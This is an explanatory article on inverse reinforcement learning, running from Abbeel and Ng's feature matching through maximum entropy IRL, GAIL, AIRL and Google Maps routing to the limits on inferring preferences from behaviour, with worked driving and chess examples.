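In step 2, the algorithm guesses a reward. It gives a feature a positive weight if the demonstrator's total for that feature is higher than the learner's, and a negative weight if it is lower. The point m usually falls between policies, so the learner reaches it by mixing them. At the start of each drive, the learner picks one policy at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it until the end.

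Suppose the two features are being in the right lane and being in a collision, with each total scaled to a share of the driving time. The demonstrator spends 60% of the time in the right lane and never collides, so the demonstrator's totals are (0.6, 0). The learner's first policy has totals of (0.2, 0.3). The first weights are (0.6 − 0.2, 0 − 0.3) = (0.4, −0.3), and the distance between the two sets of totals is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

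These weights reward the right lane and penalise collisions. Suppose the best policy for these weights has totals of (0.9, 0). On the line from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.9, 0), the point nearest to the demonstrator's totals is roughly (0.65, 0.11), which is 0.37/0.58, or about 64%, of the way along. So if the learner uses its first policy on 36% of drives and the new one on 64%, the distance to the demonstrator's totals falls from 0.5 to about 0.12.

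The next weights are about (−0.05, −0.11). They penalise the right lane because the mixture now spends slightly too much time there, not because the demonstrator's priorities have changed. The weights steer the search by correcting the mixture, so in any one round they may be very different from those priorities.

Suppose the best policy for these new weights has totals of (0.1, 0). The projection method gets only slightly closer to the demonstrator, to a distance of about 0.10, because it keeps only a single point and can't drop the first policy, which has collisions. Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, can use any mixture of the policies found so far. It would use the (0.9, 0) policy on 62.5% of drives and the (0.1, 0) policy on the rest, which matches the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments, the two algorithms converged at similar rates, with the projection method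 slightly faster.

The mixture can match the demonstrator's totals exactly without driving like the demonstrator. The demonstrator may have moved in and out of the right lane on every drive, while the mixture stays in the right lane on some drives and avoids it on others. The two ways of driving are equally good under any weights on these two features, but a passenger who cares about something else could well prefer one of them.

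A designer can also inspect the policies and choose one instead of mixing them. Abbeel and Ng prove that when the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, under the true weights. In the example, this is the (0.9, 0) policy if the driver likes the right lane and the (0.1, 0) policy if the driver dislikes it, so the designer has to know the driver's preference to choose correctly.

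### How many demonstrations does it take?

The recordings give only an estimate of μ_E. For k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator's value if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With 64 features, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the highest possible total reward. This number depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For comparison, the cloning formula of Foster and colleagues gives about 1.8 million demonstrations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, if the candidate policies include every way of assigning one of four moves to each cell. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and a learner usually needs far fewer demonstrations.

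Abbeel and Ng's experiment on such a grid confirms this. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had its own feature, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with three ways of copying the demonstrator. One repeated the demonstrator's move in any cell where it had a record and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One of these always made the demonstrator's most frequent move in that region, and the other chose moves at random in the proportions the demonstrator had used there.

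In a comparison that ran up to 100,000 demonstrations, IRL needed only a few to approach the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than any of the copying methods. Copying the demonstrator cell by cell did worst at first, because the demonstrations didn't cover most cells. Copying with rules for whole regions did better at first but never reached the demonstrator's level with any amount of data, because the best move can differ within a region. IRL needed even fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified which regions carried a reward.

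The comparison favours IRL in several ways. The IRL learner had the exact transition probabilities and an exact planner, neither of which the copying methods used. Its features were the ones the researchers had used to build the reward. Its score was that of the best policy on its list, judged by the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice. The experiment shows that knowing how the environment works and what might matter in it can replace many demonstrations. It didn't test whether IRL would keep this advantage if it had to learn those things as well.

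### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway as a task with no known reward. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane or, if it was off the road, which side it was on. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero counting as a collision. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the authors then picked a policy by inspection.

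| Style | Demonstrator's share of time in collision | Learner's share | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further to the right | 0% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.1079 |
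| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.0094 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every style, and the collision figures support this. Some other totals were less close. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learner only 32%. Abbeel and Ng couldn't score the learner against a true reward because nobody had written one down for any style. They had also chosen the features and supplied the driving themselves, so their judgment of the likeness wasn't independent.

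The drivers in the last two rows were in collision equally often, so a count of collisions could not tell them apart, but the weights suggest how their aims differed. One driver was hunting for cars, and its weight on collisions is the largest of the six that Abbeel and Ng list. The other was ignoring cars, and its weight on collisions is close to zero, while its weight on the middle lane is 0.8126.

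But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights, and the weights for the nice style show why this matters. The right lane has a weight of 0.0318 and the middle lane 0.0078, a difference of 0.024 per time step. A collision lowers the reward by 0.0767 per time step. Going by these weights alone (Abbeel and Ng do not list those for the other nine distances), a tenth of a second in collision is only as bad as about a third of a second in the middle lane instead of the right. The simulated car still avoided nearly all collisions, because on that highway it could get round other cars while losing little reward. In traffic where avoiding a car meant a long spell outside the right lane, the same weights could make hitting it the optimal choice.

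## How do later methods handle noisy demonstrators and large problems?

Later methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, so a learner can estimate the strength of a preference from how often someone acts on it. Suppose a commuter drives to work by the motorway on 80 days out of 100 and by a back road on the other 20. Most people would conclude that the commuter prefers the motorway, though not strongly enough to take it every day. Ng and Russell assumed that every choice is optimal, which would make the two routes equally good, since the commuter uses both. Feature matching can copy the commuter by mixing policies, but many different mixtures have the right feature totals, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

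### Better routes are more likely

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this assumption on a principle from statistical physics. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possibilities. Many distributions over routes have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and the principle of maximum entropy picks the most even of them. This distribution favours one route over another only as far as the totals require. If every action has a certain outcome, it takes the form

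P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

Here ζ is a trajectory, meaning a route from start to finish, and R(ζ) is the total reward along it. Z is the sum of exp(R(ζ)) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route e (about 2.72) times as likely.

With only two routes, the split depends on the gap between their rewards. If the motorway is better by 1 point, the odds are e to 1, so the model predicts a split of about 73:27. Conversely, the commuter's 80:20 split means odds of 4 to 1, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39 points.

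Doubling every reward changed nothing in the earlier methods, but here it would raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1. The size of the rewards therefore reflects both what the commuter cares about and how consistently they choose, so a careless commuter with a strong preference can look the same as a careful one with a weak preference. The 80:20 split might not involve chance at all, because a commuter who avoids the motorway every Friday would also produce it. The model would treat the Fridays as noise unless the day of the week were one of its features.

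### Fitting the weights

As in feature matching, Ziebart and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, R(ζ) = w·f(ζ), where f(ζ) lists the feature totals along the route. They chose the weights w that make the recorded routes most probable. The logarithm of a route's probability is

log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) − log Z

To improve the weights, the learner needs the gradient, which is the rate at which this quantity changes with each weight. The first term contributes f(ζ). For the second, differentiating log Z gives

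(1/Z) × Σ f(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ)) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

This is the average of the feature totals that the model itself predicts. Averaged over all the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

demonstrated features − expected features

In the commuter example, a single feature equals 1 on the motorway and 0 on the back road. With a weight of 0, the model predicts the motorway half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight should rise. With a weight of 1, the model predicts the motorway 73% of the time, and the gradient falls to about 0.07. The gradient reaches zero at a weight of 1.39.

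When the gradient is zero, the model's totals match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds. But the method produces a single policy with definite probabilities instead of an arbitrary mixture of policies. If outcomes are certain, the objective also has no local peaks lower than the best one, so climbing the gradient leads to the best fit.

The expected features are hard to compute because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and adds up exp(R) over all onward routes from each junction. The probability of taking a given road from a junction is the share of that junction's sum that comes from routes starting with that road. A second pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to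 every road. Both passes have to run again each time the weights change.

Another way to model noise is to assume that people choose each action, rather than a whole route, with a probability that depends on the best reward they could still collect afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues compared this action-based model with maximum entropy, using an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other later forks into routes 1 and 2. The action-based model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. The best route may therefore not be the most probable one in an action-based model.

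Maximum entropy's predictions depend, oddly, on how many routes there are. If the town opened an equally good street beside route 3, the predicted share of traffic in that corridor would rise from a third to a half, even though no driver would be better off.

### When outcomes are random

On a road map, turning left always leads to the street on the left, but in other tasks actions can have random outcomes. For those tasks, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions, which they presented as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other cases the approximation can be badly wrong, as the slow truck example shows.

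With the same figures as before (a gain of 1 point and a 5% risk of losing c points), the weight for staying behind the truck is e⁰ = 1, and the weight for overtaking is 0.95 × e¹ + 0.05 × e¹⁻ᶜ. If c is 100, the second part is practically zero, and the model predicts that the driver overtakes 72% of the time. If c is a million, the prediction is still 72%. The model treats the collision as one unattractive trajectory that the driver can decline, but a driver who overtakes cannot choose whether to crash. A learner that used this model could not attribute a driver's caution to a high collision penalty, and would have to attribute it to something else, such as a dislike of overtaking.

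Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain Ziebart's later solution. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours gambles. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices, given what the driver knows at the time of each choice. Maximising it leads to these equations:

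Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state, allowing for randomness in later choices. The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so a rare disaster gets its full weight. For the truck, overtaking is worth 1 − 0.05c. If c is 100, this is −4 and the driver overtakes less than 2% of the time. If c is 20, it is 0 and the driver overtakes half the time. The threshold for an optimal driver is also c = 20. When outcomes are certain, the two versions agree.

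### Twelve weeks of taxi trips

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on real drivers. They recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab taxis around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of travel. Their map had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. After dividing the recordings into about 13,000 trips, they discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

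The reward used 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. Ziebart and colleagues counted how often the prediction covered at least 90% of the distance the taxi drove. Choosing the fastest route achieved this on 43.1% of trips, maximum margin planning on 46.6%, the action-based model on 50.4% and maximum entropy on 53.0%. (Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the recorded route beats every alternative by a clear margin. Such a reward may not exist if drivers are inconsistent.) Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning a reward, and switching from the action-based model of noise to maximum entropy added only 2.6 percentage points.

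The model has so few features that a person can read the result. For example, it learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes with many short streets. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and to guess the destination from the first part of a trip.

### Replacing hand-chosen features

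Someone still had to choose the 22 features, but a neural network can replace them by computing the reward directly from a description of the state. The gradient has almost the same form, with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights replacing the features. The original method was justified as choosing the most even distribution that matches the features, and Gleave and Toyer point out that this justification no longer applies. The learner still picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, which Gleave and Toyer report seems to work well in practice.

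The expected part of the gradient is a bigger obstacle. Ziebart's two passes need a list of all the states and the transition probabilities between them, and a robot arm with continuous joint angles has no such list. Solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward would be extremely expensive. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the expected part from sample runs instead:

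1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Give each trajectory the weight exp(R)/q, where q is the probability that the policy would produce it.
3. Use the weighted average in place of the expected part of the gradient, and update the reward.
4. Improve the policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the new reward, and repeat.

Step 2 corrects for the policy not yet driving as the model predicts. Suppose the current reward favours the motorway by 1 point but the policy still picks each route half the time. A motorway run gets the weight e/0.5 ≈ 5.4 and a back-road run gets 1/0.5 = 2, which gives the 73:27 split the model predicts. If the policy hardly ever took the motorway, a few rare runs would dominate the average, so the policy has to adapt as the reward changes. Gleave and Toyer add that the original system needed several further tricks to work, including mixing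 the policy's own runs with runs that resembled the demonstrations.

### Telling the learner from the demonstrator

If the aim is to act like the demonstrator, the learner may not need a reward function. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) analyses the policy that results from inferring a reward by maximum entropy IRL and then training on it. If the reward can be any function of state-action pairs, this policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency of each pair. This amounts to feature matching with one feature for every pair.

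An exact match is useless with limited data, because the learner could never visit a state missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore developed GAIL, a method that looks for an approximate match. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data, such as images, and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, a network called the discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the demonstrator or the learner. The learner runs its policy, the discriminator trains on the new runs and the recordings, and the policy then takes a small step towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

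Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score 0. On the hardest task, making a human-shaped figure walk, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. On a four-legged robot, feature matching with a fixed set of features did worse than random actions.

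GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. For each action, the best possible discriminator outputs the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and learner's frequencies. If the commuter takes the motorway 80% of the time and the learner 50%, it outputs 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62 for the motorway and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for the back road, so the learner shifts towards the motorway. Once the learner also reaches 80%, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both, and a new agent trained on its output would have no reason to prefer either route. In practice, training never gets quite this far, and the discriminator's final output depends on the remaining differences between the demonstrator and the last version of the learner.

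Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, keeps the contest but builds the discriminator so that a reward survives it. The discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The learner's action probabilities π are already known, so only the function f has to be learned. When training succeeds, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now means exp(f) equals the demonstrator's action probabilities. For the commuter, f is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the motorway and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the back road. The difference is 1.39, the same as in maximum entropy IRL.

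In a longer task, this f still isn't a good reward to reuse, because it rewards whatever the demonstrator did in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it further:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The function h can account for the value of reaching one state rather than another, so that g represents the reward of the state itself. g provably equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the outcome of each action is certain, the true reward depends only on the state, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches its optimum. This version taught the robot with disabled front legs to crawl.

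Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance in the original environment. With 50 demonstrations on each of four standard tasks, unrestricted AIRL did about as well as GAIL. On one of these, a running task called HalfCheetah, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840 and the demonstrator scored 1,811, but AIRL with a state-only reward scored 892. Fu and colleagues also tested a discriminator that classified whole trajectories instead of single steps, and it failed on all but the simplest task.

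### What the methods cost

Cloning needs only the recordings, while every method that infers a reward or matches occupancy needs something more.

| Method | Work for each update | Access to the environment | Reward function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Supervised learning only | None | None |
| Maximum entropy IRL | A complete planning problem | Known transition probabilities | Yes |
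| Guided cost learning | A few steps of reinforcement learning | Trial runs | Yes |
| GAIL | One policy step and one discriminator step | Trial runs | None |
| AIRL | Policy and discriminator training | Trial runs | Yes, reusable under strict conditions |

GAIL needs fewer demonstrations but a great deal of trial and error. Ho and Ermon needed about as many trial runs as it had taken to train the demonstrators from the true reward. That many runs are easy to do in a simulator but not on a real road. They suggested starting from a cloned policy, which should shorten training.

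Adversarial training can also be unstable, because the policy's reward changes whenever the discriminator does. Ho and Ermon limited how much the policy could change in one step to keep noisy estimates from making it much worse.

Sometimes the method appears to succeed for the wrong reason. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, and some network designs can only produce positive rewards. With such a design, the robot learns to stay upright whatever the demonstrations contain, because longer runs earn more reward. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward at every step is enough to make a one-legged hopping robot seem competent. The same design can make success impossible when the task is to finish quickly. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on tasks of fixed length, where the sign of the reward can't have these effects.

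### Hundreds of millions of road segments

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, worked on Ziebart's problem for the whole world. Their road network had 200 million states, compared with Ziebart's 300,000. They used 110 million trips for training and another 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor to train, with the work spread over many machines. The paper describes this as the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting.

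Google had a practical reason to want a reward function instead of a policy. Every destination creates a different decision problem, so a policy has to cover every combination of location and destination. The reward for a road segment stays the same wherever the trip ends, so Google can compute it once, store it, and answer each request with an ordinary search for the best route. Running a learned policy at every junction of every requested route would have been too slow.

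To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also simplified the road graph, for example by merging a segment with only one exit with the segment after it. In a test area, this made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on route quality.

The inner planning problem remained. Maximum margin planning can solve it quickly, because it compares the recorded trip with a single best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find. But the method works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy IRL handles inconsistency by considering every route, which is slow. It can also break down if the penalty for driving is too low. Suppose each junction offers three ways on and each segment carries a penalty c. Each extra segment triples the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each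 by e⁻ᶜ, so if c is below ln 3 ≈ 1.1, endless detours dominate and the sum Z is infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw this problem as sudden jumps in the training loss and had to choose their settings carefully to manage it.

The Receding Horizon Inverse Planning algorithm combines the two approaches. It first computes the best route to the destination from every junction, then runs Ziebart's backward calculation for only H steps, starting from those values. From any point on the recorded trip, the resulting policy chooses randomly for H steps, with better options more likely, and then follows the single best route. The difference between the policy's road use and the driver's gives the gradient. The algorithm reduces to maximum margin planning when H is 0, the action-based model from the taxi study when H is 1, and maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit.

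The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate, by 0.23 percentage points for driving. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people plan this way too, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest. Such a small gain in accuracy is thin evidence for this, and the faster training is a stronger argument for the method.

The baseline was a reward function that people had written and tuned by hand. It took the predicted travel time and added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of trips on which the model's best route matched the traveller's route exactly, segment for segment. They first compared models in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham:

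| How the model chose the route | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| New algorithm, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| New algorithm, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| New algorithm, neural network plus a separate reward for every segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

They then trained the last of these models worldwide for driving. Exact matches rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. This is the lower figure in the study's headline claim of a 16–24% improvement in route quality, and the upper figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes both gains as global, but the two-wheeler result comes only from the nine test areas because Google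 had no worldwide two-wheeler data.

An exact match is a strict test, since one different turn makes the whole trip count as a failure. A more lenient measure is the share of all segments on the two routes that appear on both. On this measure, the worldwide driving result rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a relative gain of about 4%. Neither measure shows directly that the new routes are better. The recorded trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were probably following the route Google Maps had suggested. This would tend to favour the existing baseline and understate the improvement. Barnes mentions live experiments with users and calls the results "intuitive wins", but gives no figures.

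In the same table, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added less than 1 percentage point. A little over half of the total gain over the baseline came from giving every road segment its own reward. Those rewards can't help on a road that no one has driven yet.

Many of the largest segment rewards corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The model learned to send people that way by placing a large reward on the gated segment. This produced the right route, but it represented the drivers' knowledge that the gate was open as if it were a preference for that stretch of road. If the gate closed for good, the same reward would keep sending drivers to it.

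## Can demonstrations settle what the demonstrator wants?

More recordings from Nottingham's gated road would not correct the inferred reward, because a demonstrator who likes that stretch of road takes the same routes as one who believes the gate is open. Any set of demonstrations, however large, has the same problem. How much this matters depends on whether the demonstrator is rational and on where the learner will use the reward.

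### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, their behaviour is compatible with a reward of zero everywhere and doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. A learner can deal with both problems by excluding the zero reward and picking a scale.

Potential-based shaping is harder to exclude. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

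R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

AIRL uses the same form to separate the reward of a state from the value of reaching it. On a drive through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. All drives from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

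An example town has three states: the start, a village and the destination, where the drive ends. From the start, a driver can go straight to the destination or turn left to the village and reach the destination in one more step. Only arriving at the destination earns points. It earns 10, and γ is 0.9. Going straight is worth 10 and the detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a rational driver goes straight. We then give the village a potential of 20 and the other two states a potential of 0.

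| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to destination | 10 | 10 |
| Start to village | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Village to destination | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the shaped reward the detour is worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, the same as before. Anyone who took the shaped rewards as the driver's preferences would conclude that the driver, who never goes to the village, loves arriving there and hates leaving.

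Occasional mistakes by the driver would not reveal the difference. In the noisy-rationality model, how often the driver takes an action depends on how its value compares with the values of the other actions in the same state, and shaping lowers all of these values by the same amount, Φ(s).

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. Such functions can differ by positive scaling, by shaping, and by shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged. For example, a 5% chance of losing 100 points has the same average as a certain loss of 5. A driver who won't overtake a slow truck might dread a collision or might dislike overtaking, and nothing they do on that road can show which. A driver who always takes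 the best action reveals even less, since their choices don't show how much worse the alternatives are.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the learner drives in the same town, it can use either column of the table, because both send it straight to the destination. Skalse and Abate also show that changing the starting state is harmless. In this town, a drive that starts in the village has only one way to go anyway.

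Suppose that a new one-way system brings every left turn back to the start. The shaping formula gives such a turn 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 points, so the full formula would still give the right answer. But a learner can't get that number from the old town, where left turns always led to the village. If it has stored one reward for each state and action, it will expect 18 points for turning left, wherever the turn leads. Circling for ever would then be worth 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180 points, against 10 for arriving. Fu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved the wall in their maze.

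The same thing can happen in the truck example without any change to the road layout. If better brakes cut the risk of a collision from 5% to 0.1%, the expected loss from overtaking falls from 5 points to 0.1, while the time saved is still worth 1 point. A driver who dreads collisions should then start overtaking, but a learner that had recorded a fixed dislike of 5 points for overtaking would stay behind the truck.

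Skalse and Abate prove that changing the discount factor can make transfer fail, just as changing the transition probabilities can, even if the learner's model describes the demonstrator perfectly and the recordings are unlimited. Transfer can still succeed if the learner happens to pick a good reward or knows something that narrows the choice. For instance, knowing that only arrival matters would exclude the shaped column.

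### Choosing where to watch

Watching the driver in the town with the one-way system would help, because if the driver still goes straight there, a reward of 18 for every left turn must be wrong. Demonstrations under different transition probabilities rule out different reward functions, so a learner that can choose the conditions should choose those that rule out the most.

Villin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in November 2026. The learner keeps an estimate of the reward weights and tracks which combinations of weights the demonstrations have determined. For each available environment, it calculates how strongly the best policy there depends on the combinations that are still uncertain. It then selects the environment where that dependence is greatest for the next demonstration. An early estimate is too poor to guide this choice, so the version with a theoretical guarantee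 first cycles through all the environments.

In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. A learner that chose actively from the beginning did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The version with the guarantee caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other cells are worth the same.

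Villin and colleagues also tested their method on sets of ten randomly generated environments. Actively choosing between environments brought no advantage when all ten gave the same information about the reward, but it helped when some were much more informative than others. In those uneven sets, after 100 demonstrations, the largest shortfall over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 for active choice, 0.20 for cycling, and 0.24 for IRL from a single environment. Behavioural cloning from a single environment scored 0.20, so the inferred reward transferred slightly worse than a copied policy when both were learned from one environment. Rewards are usually said to transfer better than policies, but this seems to require demonstrations from several environments, at least in problems like these.

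The environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the learner knew the features and how noisy the demonstrator was. Even by actively choosing environments, the learner can't identify a part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. The demonstrator also has to act nearly optimally in every environment the learner picks, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to any shortfall.

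### The losing chess player

Suppose a chess player loses nearly every game. The player may be unskilled and want to win, or skilled and want to lose. The player would keep losing against new opponents and with new openings, and either explanation could account for those losses too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity survives any amount of observation. Their argument treats behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants. A planner p, rational or not, turns the reward function into the policy π:

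p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias, but the observer sees only the policy, π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy. The observer can then predict what the person would do in every situation and would learn nothing from watching further.

The next step is that every reward function fits every policy. For any R, there is a planner that produces π regardless of the reward it receives, and this planner combined with R predicts the behaviour perfectly. The proof takes one line. In the chess example, all the explanations in this table predict the same moves:

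| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, wants to win | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Looks for good moves and often misses them | Win |
| Negated pair | −1 for a win, +1 for a loss | Treats every reward as the unskilled planner would treat its opposite | Lose |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward | Anything |
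| Greedy planner | 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward | Repeat the player's moves |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Avoid the player's moves |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. These explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, but only because each contains a copy of it.

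An explanation that predicts well can therefore be useless, or even harmful, as a guide to what the player would like a machine to do. Regret measures the loss from a wrong choice. It is the value, under the true reward, of the best policy minus that of the policy the machine follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret.

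A choice between two buttons shows why the lowest regret a machine can guarantee is half the maximum. The machine knows only that each button is worth between −1 and 1. If it always presses the left one, left may be worth −1 and right 1, which gives the maximum regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, it averages 0 in that case, and its expected regret is 1. No policy can guarantee less than that. A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner can hedge in this way, but it can't use the behaviour it has observed to do better.

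### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

In science, many hypotheses usually fit the same data, and researchers prefer the simplest. The explanation with an indifferent planner looks contrived, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has four steps:

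1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length.
3. A few lines also turn the true pair into its negation, so the two have nearly the same length.
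4. The true pair is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how serious they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for suitable programming languages but offer the fourth as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how strong the effect was for each person and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known decision puzzle, and that some changed their minds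 after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour.

The fourth step is the weakest. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the player's moves come from a wish to win and a search that looks only two moves ahead, a program with those two parts may be shorter than any other program that generates the moves. The degenerate pairs would then be a few lines longer than the true one. The true pair contains information that the moves alone don't, but so does every program that generates the moves, including the shortest.

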